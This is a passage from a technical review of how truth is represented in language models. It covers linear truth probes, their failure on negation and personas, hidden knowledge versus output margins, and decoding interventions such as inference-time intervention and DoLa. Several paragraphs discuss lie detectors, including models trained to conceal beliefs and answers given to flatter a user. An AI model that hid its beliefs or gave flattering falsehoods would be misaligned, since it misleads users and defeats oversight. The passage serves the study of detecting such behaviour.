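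Truth is not the only property that differs between a "Yes" and a "No", however, and the method may settle on another one.

### Why a text predictor would form a truth direction

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether the text is true or false, so it is not obvious why the model would track the difference. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that falsehoods tend to occur together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

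To test whether this incentive is enough, they trained very small models on artificial texts of four tokens, a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct in a share *ρ* of the texts and random in the rest.

Suppose that a model has memorised all the right attributes but ignores whether the first one was right. Its best strategy is to give the right second attribute a probability of about *ρ* every time. A model that does notice can be nearly certain after a right attribute and spread its probability evenly after a wrong one. With a large number of possible attributes, noticing saves

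*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

bits of prediction error on each text. This is 1 bit if half the texts are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even this small benefit was enough for a truth direction to form in a one-layer model trained with *ρ* at 0.99. The model memorised the right attributes within the first 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly at about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident of the right attribute after a wrong one.

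When the model reads "capital of France", it retrieves its stored attribute, Paris. When it then reads the attribute in the text, it subtracts that attribute from the stored one. It similarly compares "capital of France" with the subject that goes with the attribute it has just read. Everything cancels if the text has "Paris", but if it has "Rome", the mismatched parts remain and make the hidden state longer.

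A linear probe measures a state along one direction, so it cannot yet detect this difference in length. But the model then rescales every hidden state to the same length, a step called normalisation. Suppose the true and false states have a part they share, of length 3, and the false state also has mismatched parts of length 2 at right angles to it. The true state then has length 3, and the false one has length √(9 + 4), or about 3.6. After the model divides each state by its length, the shared part measures 1 in the true state and 0.83 in the false one. A probe along the direction of the shared part can now separate them with a cut-off of 0.9. The rescaling also benefits the model by making its next prediction sharper after a true statement.

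In these artificial texts, "true" just means the attribute that appears most often with the subject. If a myth is more common in the training data than its correction, this mechanism would classify the myth as true. A developer who used this signal could stop a model from repeating rare errors but would reinforce popular ones. Real models may do somewhat better, because real facts have logical connections that the artificial ones lack, and a model might use these to detect when a popular claim conflicts with the rest of what it has learnt.

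A truth direction also doesn't make a model truthful. After a false statement, the toy model uses the direction to lower the probability of the right answer. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability it gave to the right language in the next sentence was less than a quarter of what it was after two true ones.

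The incentive to form a truth direction depends on the training text containing falsehoods. When every training text was true, the models whose attention was also trained formed no truth direction. Removing every error from a training set might therefore remove the signal that a probe needs. However, a direction still formed when only one text in a thousand was false, and every real collection of text contains more errors than that.

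Ravfogel and colleagues have less evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that nobody was arrested could count as false. The finding therefore supports the idea that denials cluster, and only indirectly supports the idea that errors do. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible way for a truth direction to arise, and probably not the only one.

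### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

A truth signal in a model's hidden states is worth reading only if it adds information that the model's outputs lack. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal states ranks right answers above wrong ones clearly better than any score computed from its token probabilities. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) makes this comparison under unusually strict conditions.

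Each test item gave a model the premises of a logical argument and a possible conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. It did in 600 items. In the other 600, one change to the meaning, often just a "not", made the conclusion wrong. In one item, the valid conclusion was that an application builds successfully and a module is marked as tested, and the altered version swapped the application and the module. The labels are exact, and because the whole answer is YES or NO, a probe can't rely on the answer's style or length.

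Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Anyone judging by its answers would conclude that it could not do the task at all.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression probe to the model's hidden states at layer 18. They trained the probe on 29 forms of argument, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30. The probe's AUC was 0.964. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random valid conclusion above a random altered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

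Some of this signal came from how plausible the conclusions were on their own. A probe still scored 0.817 when the model was given only the conclusion, without the premises. But when the altered conclusion kept the same words and swapped who did what to whom, that score fell to 0.592, compared with 0.915 when the model was also given the premises. So the model was doing some of the logic, even though none of it showed in its answers.

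The model's output probabilities, however, distinguished valid conclusions from altered ones fairly well. The margin is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, so a model that must choose between the two words answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Without any probe, the margin had an AUC of 0.887. All 1,200 margins were above zero, which is why the model always answered YES, but valid conclusions usually had higher margins than altered ones. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and its altered version has a margin of 2.5, the model ranks them correctly but answers YES to both.

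Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on forms of argument that Villuri and colleagues had not used to choose the cut-off. Setting it at the median margin worked just as well, but this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Showing the model four worked examples gave 81.4% accuracy, mainly by centring the margins around zero. Letting the model reason at length before answering gave 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

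| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

In the larger models, the probe adds almost nothing beyond the margin. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin also avoids that problem.

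The probe was right on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 items that the model got right. Replacing the model's verdicts with the probe's would therefore gain about 22 correct answers in 1,200.

Training on human feedback did not cause the small model's tendency to agree with everything. The 0.6B base model already leaned heavily towards YES, while the 4B base model did not.

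### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the same comparison to diagnose why a model's answers are uninformative.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new cut-off or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Methods that use the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that only reads out what the model has computed |

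People who make the tractability argument usually assume that the knowledge is concealed. In the logic task, most of it was only miscalibrated, and a developer could recover it without looking inside the model. This supports the idea that truthfulness can be improved, but it weakens the case that probes are essential to improving it.

If the verdict is absent from the model, the developer has to give the model more knowledge or more computation. To produce such a case, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it had ended at a given position. The wrong positions were correct answers to other items, so the position alone gave no clue. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was little information to recover. With two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704,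 which suggests that the model worked out part of the answer and that the margin did not fully reflect that part.

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a verdict is absent, since the model could store it in a form that such a probe cannot read. Some failures fit none of the three diagnoses. When Villuri and colleagues asked the 4B model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. An AUC that low means the margin almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, which changing the cut-off cannot correct.

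The cut-off also has limited use in practice. A cut-off fitted to one wording of the question was 63% to 83% accurate on other wordings, so a developer would have to refit it for each prompt. Open questions have no single margin to measure, although a developer could ask the model afterwards whether its answer was right.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their experiments support this for artificial logic problems in English and models with up to 8 billion weights. But these problems test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether it is true. For factual questions, they cite a 40% relative gap that *Inside-Out* found between internal scores and scores based on token probabilities. They did not repeat that experiment, so factual knowledge may well be more hidden than judgments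 about logic are.

### Probes on answers that models write themselves

Researchers more often have a model write an answer and then test whether a probe can predict if the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tried this, having models write the conclusions themselves and using two other language models to judge them. For the 4B model, the probe reached an AUC of 0.818 under a strict standard of correctness, but a classifier given only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.947.

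The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so their errors were obvious. Under the strict standard, as few as 5.5% of the answers were correct. Current chatbots are very different, and their false answers tend to be complete and fluent. Length and format would have done little to identify the three invented titles for Kalai's dissertation as false, for example. The experiment therefore leaves open whether hidden states contain more information than the text of such answers, but it shows that a high probe score is not enough to establish that they do.

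How researchers label answers can also inflate a probe's score. When Villuri and colleagues labelled answers by matching keywords, the probe's AUC rose to 0.856, but the visible features still did slightly better, at 0.870. Whether an answer matches the keywords depends partly on its length and completeness, so a probe can predict the label from those properties without any signal of truth.

Similar doubts apply to some of the standard benchmarks. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports that probes classify at least 80% of items correctly on each of TruthfulQA, HaluEval and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. But Namjoo and colleagues found that an answer's length is a strong clue to its label in HaluEval, and that its wording is a clue in TruthfulQA. Before concluding that a probe detects truth, researchers should check that it outperforms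 a classifier that sees only such features, rather than just chance.

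## What a truth probe detects

A truth probe outputs a number that researchers usually read as the probability that a statement is true. But training only makes this number match the labels. If another property matches the labels equally well, the probe may detect that property instead, and its accuracy on similar statements won't show which property it detects.

### Properties that match truth

Suppose a developer trains a probe on four statements. She labels "Paris is in France" and "Penguins are birds" true, and "Paris is in Peru" and "Penguins are insects" false. The true statements are also more plausible, appear more often in text, are more widely believed, have more probable wording, and are easier for a model to recall. A probe that detects any of these properties will label all four statements correctly, and testing it on ten thousand more statements of the same kind would not show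 that it detects something other than truth.

To find out what the probe detects, the developer needs statements on which truth and the other property disagree.

| Property | Test statement | Does it have the property? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "Oxford University is older than the Aztec Empire." | No | Yes |
| Frequent in text | "The moon is made of green cheese." | Yes | No |
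| Commonly believed | "People use only 10% of their brains." | Yes | No |
| Probable wording | "In France the city of Paris is." | No | Yes |
| Easy to recall | "Mâcon is in France." | No | Yes |

A probe that labels all five correctly isn't simply detecting one of these properties, but it could be detecting one of many others. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) suggests "true and easily verified online", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community", among others. It argues that developers can't rule out every such property, because they can only use statements that they can label with confidence. For example, a true statement that no scientist accepts would help show whether a probe detects truth or scientific acceptance, but nobody can confidently label such a statement as true.

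Faulty labels make this worse. One dataset that Levinstein and Herrmann used contains the statement that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true. If such statements are labeled "true", a probe that detects common belief will score higher than one that detects truth.

### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a kind of probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small neural network that reads one hidden state. They trained it on hidden states from LLaMA 30b, a 2023 language model, using statements labelled true or false about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probe then correctly labelled 81–83% of statements about scientific facts, a topic left out of the training, depending on which layer it read. This looks like good evidence of a general truth signal.

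They then negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would classify each negated statement the same way as the original and score about 18%. The negation therefore had some effect on the probe's output, but too little.

More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the un-negated version of every test statement and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated facts was only 53–60%.

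Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for a probe that gives a claim and its negation opposite values. In one layer the loss was almost zero (0.003), so the probe was excellent by the method's own standard. But it had learned to detect "not", giving the un-negated statements an average of 0.99 and the negated ones 0.01, although about half of each group were true. Its accuracy was 57%, where the minimum is 50%. The method subtracts each group's average hidden state to hide this difference from the probe. Levinstein and Herrmann did this too, but their probe was a small neural network, which may have found differences that remain when the averages are equal.

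*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem is general, because arbitrary features can satisfy the method's formula. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of any question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. Each pair of scores would add up to one and contain a zero, so the loss would be zero. But the probe would answer "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

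If many features have a low loss, something else must determine which one the method finds. Farquhar and colleagues conclude from their experiments that existing unsupervised methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. In the settings they report, that feature was not knowledge. Truth may sometimes be the most prominent feature, which would explain why Burns and colleagues got fairly good results, but a developer without labels can't tell whether the most prominent feature is truth.

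### Conditions for a belief

A probe reads only the model's hidden states, so at best it detects what the model represents as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that such a representation should meet to count as a belief, each of which is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the values a probe reads from it are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
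- Coherence: the values fit together logically and don't change with rephrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: one way of reading the representation works for every subject, whether cities, numbers or job applicants.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces text.

Herrmann and Levinstein explain the accuracy condition, which may seem odd because people have false beliefs, by comparing it to interpreting a foreign language. An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before working out what the speaker thinks about monetary policy.

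Accuracy and coherence together are not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because many of the rival properties satisfy both. Common belief, for instance, is fairly coherent, because most people who believe a claim also disbelieve its negation. Uniformity would help most with unlabelled claims, because a developer could then fit the probe on one subject and use it on another.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use condition by imagining a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Suppose a researcher changes the model's hidden states so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a case that fails this condition, in which a man whose uncle is always wrong about the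 stock market predicts the opposite of whatever his uncle says. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle's opinions, but they are not what his uncle believes.

The conditions of coherence, uniformity and use matter even to a developer who only wants fewer false outputs, because they give her some reason to expect the probe to stay accurate on claims she can't check. An accurate probe could filter out false answers even if it detected something other than the model's beliefs, just as the nephew's forecasts are useful. But his forecasts will fail as soon as the uncle starts getting things right, and such a probe could fail in a similar way.

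### Larger models and later layers

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed on negated statements because of the language model rather than the probing method. For each of eight models from the Llama family, they trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

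| Language model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 of 6 |

The probes worked better on more capable models, where all four kinds performed about equally well. This supports the view that the language model matters more than the design of the probe. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success. This rules out the systematic reversal Levinstein and Herrmann found, but a probe with an AUC of 0.55 would be of little use.

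In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse with "or" on three of the six topics. Bao and colleagues report that such probes also work on answers to questions, including answers based on a supplied passage.

They also checked whether probes would find a truth direction in an untrained model. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for statements about animals had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all of them reached 1.0 in the trained model. The signal therefore comes from pretraining. But pretraining could equally well produce a signal of common belief, so this control doesn't show that the probes detect truth.

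The choice of layer explains some of the failures. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted a probe at each of the 32 layers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

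Poulis and colleagues compared two directions: a general one that separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and one that reverses for negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Bao and colleagues read layer 12 in the base version of this model and layer 13 in the instruction-tuned one, so the two failures out of six may have come from reading slightly too early a layer.

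This can't explain the failure in LLaMA 30b, where Levinstein and Herrmann read only the last few of 60 layers. That failure may have occurred because the model was older, or because the final layers mostly serve to predict the next token.

### Harder tasks, instructions and context

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer between tasks. The results below are from layer 25 of the same model.

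| Training statements | Test statements | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one step ("37 + 15 = 52") | Plain, negated and joined statements about cities | 0.96 |
| The same, after an instruction to judge correctness | The same | 1.00 |
| Sums with two steps | Sums with three steps | below 0.65 |
| Counting among two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
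| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |

Probes trained on sums transfer to statements about cities, which is some of the best evidence that probes can detect something like truth. Most people have no opinion about whether 37 plus 15 is 52, so a probe trained on such sums is unlikely to be detecting common belief. It could still be detecting how easily the model confirms a statement, since a one-step sum and the location of Paris are both easy to confirm.

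The counting results fit that suspicion. A probe trained on two-city lists barely beat chance on five-city lists, although the model had learned where the cities were. A probe trained on five-city lists did much better, so some of the information was present, but in a different direction. Poulis and colleagues point out that a list of two can be checked without counting, and that the harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the drop. They probed only the final token and didn't have the model write out any reasoning first.

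Instructions alone can change the direction that separates true statements from false ones. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. Probes fitted without the question did much worse in some layers when it was added. A developer should therefore fit the probe with the same prompt that she will use later.

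Background text has a similar effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* compared the truth directions of four models with and without a relevant passage, such as a fact-checking article. The directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closer in the middle layers, but never coincided. They differed more when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. These angles don't prove that a probe would fail, because two different directions can still sort statements the same way. But they are a reason to test probes on chatbots with web search, which often retrieve text that contradicts the training data.

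A probe's performance also depends on the wording of the statement itself. Poulis and colleagues report that *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (Haller et al., 2025) distorted the test statements and likewise found truth probes more fragile than earlier research had assumed.

Probes face a harder test when a model plays a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier research on 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three language models, which had adopted personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. If only the false answers come from a conspiracy theorist, a probe can score well by detecting the persona rather than the falsehood. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted this kind of difficulty for unsupervised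 methods, which may be unable to tell what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows.

### Statements the model knows nothing about

A probe with only two labels has to classify every statement as true or false, including statements about things the model has never encountered. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third label, "neither". A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and "neither" if it supports neither one enough. The third label means only that the model lacks the knowledge to classify the statement, whereas a vague statement such as "a man of 180 cm is tall" may lack a truth value no matter who judges it.

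The researchers couldn't search the models' training data to find what was missing from it, so they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these statements with true and false ones about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights.

Their own probe differs from the usual kind in three ways. It has a separate direction for each of the three labels. It reads the hidden state of every token, because the hidden state at the full stop may not contain all the information. It can also output a set of labels instead of a single one, with a chosen probability, such as 90%, that the set includes the correct label. A set that contains both "true" and "false" indicates uncertainty.

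The ordinary probes, which had learned only "true" and "false", often put statements about the invented cities in one of those two groups with high confidence. They did so even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted a statement as "neither" whenever a probe's set of labels did not contain exactly one label. Their own probe classified statements more accurately and transferred better between the three subjects. Asking the models directly gave lopsided results, with some models choosing "false" far too often.

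This is good evidence that a two-label probe can be confident about a statement for no good reason, but weaker evidence that models represent ignorance. The third direction may detect strange words, such as "Staakess" and "Marbate", rather than ignorance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that the invented statements still need validation as stand-ins for what models don't know. Statements about obscure real towns would be a better test.

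The definition also needs "support" to mean something more than probability, such as having specific information about the subject. Suppose a model has no information about the city of Bissau and spreads its probability evenly over 200 countries. It then gives "Bissau is in Congo" a probability of 0.5% and the negation 99.5%. If "support" meant probability, the statement would count as false and not as "neither".

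Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsity are not opposite ends of one line, because the directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites. But each direction also had to exclude the "neither" statements. Suppose a model represents truth along one line and familiarity along another, and the "neither" statements are unfamiliar. The best direction for "true" then points towards true and familiar, and the best direction for "false" points towards false and familiar. Because both point towards familiar, they are not opposites, even though truth lies on a single line.

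They also tested whether the model uses these directions, with mixed results. Just before the model produced the final part of a statement, such as a country's name, they shifted its hidden states along each probe's direction and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. On a standardised scale, the gap between the two effects was 0.44 for their "true" direction and 0.16 for the difference-in-means direction. A probe by Bürger and colleagues reached 0.41, even though it classified statements less accurately and transferred poorly.

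### Truth or the model's preferred answer

Yu, Li and colleagues (*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) think these probes measure how strongly the model prefers an answer, and doubt that the probes detect a concept of truth.

A model can express one answer in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia responds "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It's Canberra" 20% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. Yu and colleagues call the set of responses that give the same answer a basin, and their total probability the answer's mass. Canberra's mass is 0.7 and Sydney's is 0.3. Mass differs from the probability of a particular wording, which Marks and Tegmark had already shown to be a poor explanation of their probes.

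If a probe detects mass, we should be able to train one without any right answers. Yu and colleagues trained probes on multiple-choice science questions using only pairs of wrong answers, with the one the model preferred as the positive example. For the Australian question, such a pair could be Sydney and Perth. These probes scored the correct answer highest on 70–83% of new questions, depending on the model. Choosing the answer whose wording had the highest average log-probability was right only 50–65% of the time.

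In another experiment they trained two probes with correct labels but on different questions. The first learned from questions on which the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and the second from questions on which it strongly preferred a wrong one. They tested both probes on the same new questions, using four models and three datasets covering science, social bias and safety. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first probe did better than the average log-probability and the second did worse. If the models had a prominent truth signal separate from their preferences, the second probe should have found it, because its labels were correct.

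Another possible reading of this result is that when a model strongly prefers a wrong answer, it believes that answer. If so, the second probe had to learn to choose what the model believes to be false, and it would do badly on questions where the model's beliefs are right. Mass would then be close to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by belief, and a probe that detects it would be working as intended.

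The two readings differ when a model is more likely to output an answer it represents as false, for instance to flatter a user. A probe for belief would classify that answer as false, while a probe for mass would classify it as true. The experiments on science questions can't distinguish between the two readings, since the model had no particular reason to output anything it represented as false.

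Even if Yu and colleagues are right, the probe may still improve answers, because the most probable wording often doesn't express the answer with the highest total probability across all its wordings. But a developer could also find the model's preferred answer by sampling several responses and counting how often each answer appears, or by showing the model the options. This fits Villuri and colleagues' finding that probes on larger models added almost nothing to the model's own answer scores. Yu and colleagues' account would also mean that a probe can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

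### Using a probe without labels

A developer who wants to use a probe on unlabelled claims should therefore check that it beats these simpler signals, particularly on questions where the model's preferred answer is wrong. A probe that always agrees with the model can still score well on average across all questions. She should also test the probe on popular falsehoods and unpopular truths, and compare true and false answers written under the same prompt.

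She needs to fix the layer, the prompt and the cut-off in advance, because she can't use accuracy to choose them when the claims have no labels. Published results often benefit from choices based on accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann, for example, kept the most accurate of ten probes for each dataset and layer.

If a researcher also wants to catch a model that conceals what it represents as true, she needs models whose beliefs she has established in some other way. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Four kinds of lie detector, two of them probes, had been tested on 31 models that were merely told to lie, and did better on the more capable ones. Both probes did much worse on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because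 Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning.

As with any grader, specialists should check a random sample of the claims that the probe labels true. If they check 200 and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such claims are false. This result applies only to the model and kind of claim tested, so the developer must repeat the check when either changes.

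Nobody can draw such a sample from claims that no specialist can judge, so the developer can only measure how the probe's accuracy changes as claims get harder, and extrapolate. In the counting task, the two-city probe was almost perfect on lists of two cities, but its AUC fell to 0.57 on lists of five.

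## Changing a model's answers while it generates them

A probe reads a model's hidden states but doesn't change its answers. To make the answers more truthful, a developer has to act on the probe's output. One way that takes little compute is to alter the model's calculations while it generates text, which researchers call a decoding intervention. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model and can switch the intervention off.

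### Shifting the outputs of attention heads

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, has 1,024 of them, and each adds its own vector to the token's hidden state. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used the heads whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones. Their method has five steps:

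1. Run the model on questions from TruthfulQA, each paired with an answer labelled true or false, and record every head's output at the end of the answer.
2. Fit one probe to each head. Many of these probes did no better than chance, while the best labelled 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.
3. Keep the heads with the best probes, 48 in this case.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction **θ** from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, and the standard deviation σ of its outputs along that direction.
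5. Whenever the model computes a new token, replace the head's output **z** with

**z** + ασ**θ**

The developer chooses the strength α. Li and colleagues set it to 15, so each chosen head's output moves by 15 standard deviations at every token, whatever the question. The added vector never changes, so a developer can build it into the model once without adding computation when the model runs. The labels in TruthfulQA's answer key determine which heads are changed and in which direction, so the answer key is the method's proxy for truth.

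Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, had Llama2-Chat-7B answer each question at five intervention strengths, and found that different questions needed different strengths. For some, such as which flag is red with a gold star, none of the five worked. They therefore trained a small network to judge the five answers from their hidden states. The system gives the most confident answer that the network accepts, or says "I have no comment" if it accepts none. On questions that people had typed into Google, this raised a score combining truthfulness and accuracy from 29.2 to 38.8, while the best single strength reached 31.7. Some of the gain came from abstaining. Giving the most confident answer without the network, and abstaining when confidence was below 60%, scored 33.5.

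### Contrasting layers and models

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, took the step that turns the final layer's hidden state into probabilities and applied it to earlier layers, to see what the model would have predicted there. When LLaMA-7B was about to write a name or a date, such as the year of Wole Soyinka's Nobel Prize, its predictions kept changing until the last few layers. For words like "was", they had settled by the middle. Chuang and colleagues took this to mean that factual knowledge enters late, and designed DoLa to favour tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the final one:

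score of a token = log *q_N*(token) − log *q_M*(token)

Here *q_N* is the probability from the final layer and *q_M* is the probability from an earlier layer, *M*. For each new token, the program chooses *M* as the candidate layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. It then turns the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose the model has to name the capital of Washington State. An early layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 10%, and the final layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 40%. Ordinary decoding picks Seattle. Under DoLa, Seattle scores log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and Olympia scores log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. Converting these scores to probabilities over the two cities gives Olympia 80%.

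The subtraction alone would sometimes favor a nonsensical token. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a hundredfold increase and would score higher than Olympia. DoLa therefore considers only tokens whose final-layer probability is at least a tenth of the top token's.

DoLa uses this late rise in probability as its proxy. Computing the rise takes no labels, although Chuang and colleagues used TruthfulQA answers to choose the range of candidate layers. A myth's probability could rise in the same way if the model had learned the myth in training, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct such misinformation.

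They took the subtraction from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which applies it to two models, an "expert" and a weaker "amateur":

score of a token = log *p*(expert) − log *p*(amateur)

The proxy here is whatever the stronger model assigns a higher probability than the weaker one does. That includes knowledge the weaker model lacks, but also any other habit that distinguishes the two. When Chuang and colleagues used LLaMA-33B as the expert and LLaMA-7B as the amateur, the share of questions answered with "I have no comment" rose from 38.1% to 62.7%. They suspect that the larger model was better at following the prompt, which suggests this reply, and that subtracting the smaller model's scores exaggerated the difference.

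### Borrowing from stored answers

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, use a small store of answers that people have checked. They slide a window of eight tokens along each answer. For every position they store a vector summarising the eight tokens, together with the logits the model computes for the next one. When the model later answers a new question, the program compares its last eight tokens with the stored windows, keeps those above a similarity threshold, and averages their logits, giving closer matches more weight. It then computes

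final logits = model's logits + α × averaged stored logits

with α at about 0.3 to 0.5 for the best results. If no window is similar enough, the model's own logits stand. In one example, the stored logits turned an answer that would have begun "The Yeti" into one about "The coelacanth".

The proxy is resemblance to a truthful answer. The store contains what the model predicted while processing a true text, not the facts themselves in any usable form. It can therefore help a model phrase an answer as a careful writer would, but it helps little with subjects that no stored answer covers.

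On 417 TruthfulQA questions, the method raised the share of true answers by 1.7 to 5.7 points in four instruction-tuned models, which are already trained to respond as assistants. When the stored answers came from another dataset, the gains were 0.0 to 4.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, Nguyen and colleagues also removed the stored windows that exactly matched the text the model had just written, and the gain fell from 1.7 points to 0.2. An exact match doesn't necessarily reveal an answer, since it may be a stock phrase. But 1.7 points is only seven questions, so this gain is weak evidence that the model became more truthful.

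### The first results on TruthfulQA

The earlier methods had produced much larger gains. Most of the models were base models, and Alpaca and Vicuna were early chatbots fine-tuned from LLaMA.

| Method and model | True answers | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% |
| Inference-time intervention, Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
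| Inference-time intervention, Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |
| DoLa, LLaMA-7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
| DoLa, LLaMA-33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| DoLa, LLaMA-65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 34.8% → 49.2% |
| Contrastive decoding, LLaMA-33B | 62.5% → 81.5% | 31.7% → 36.7% |

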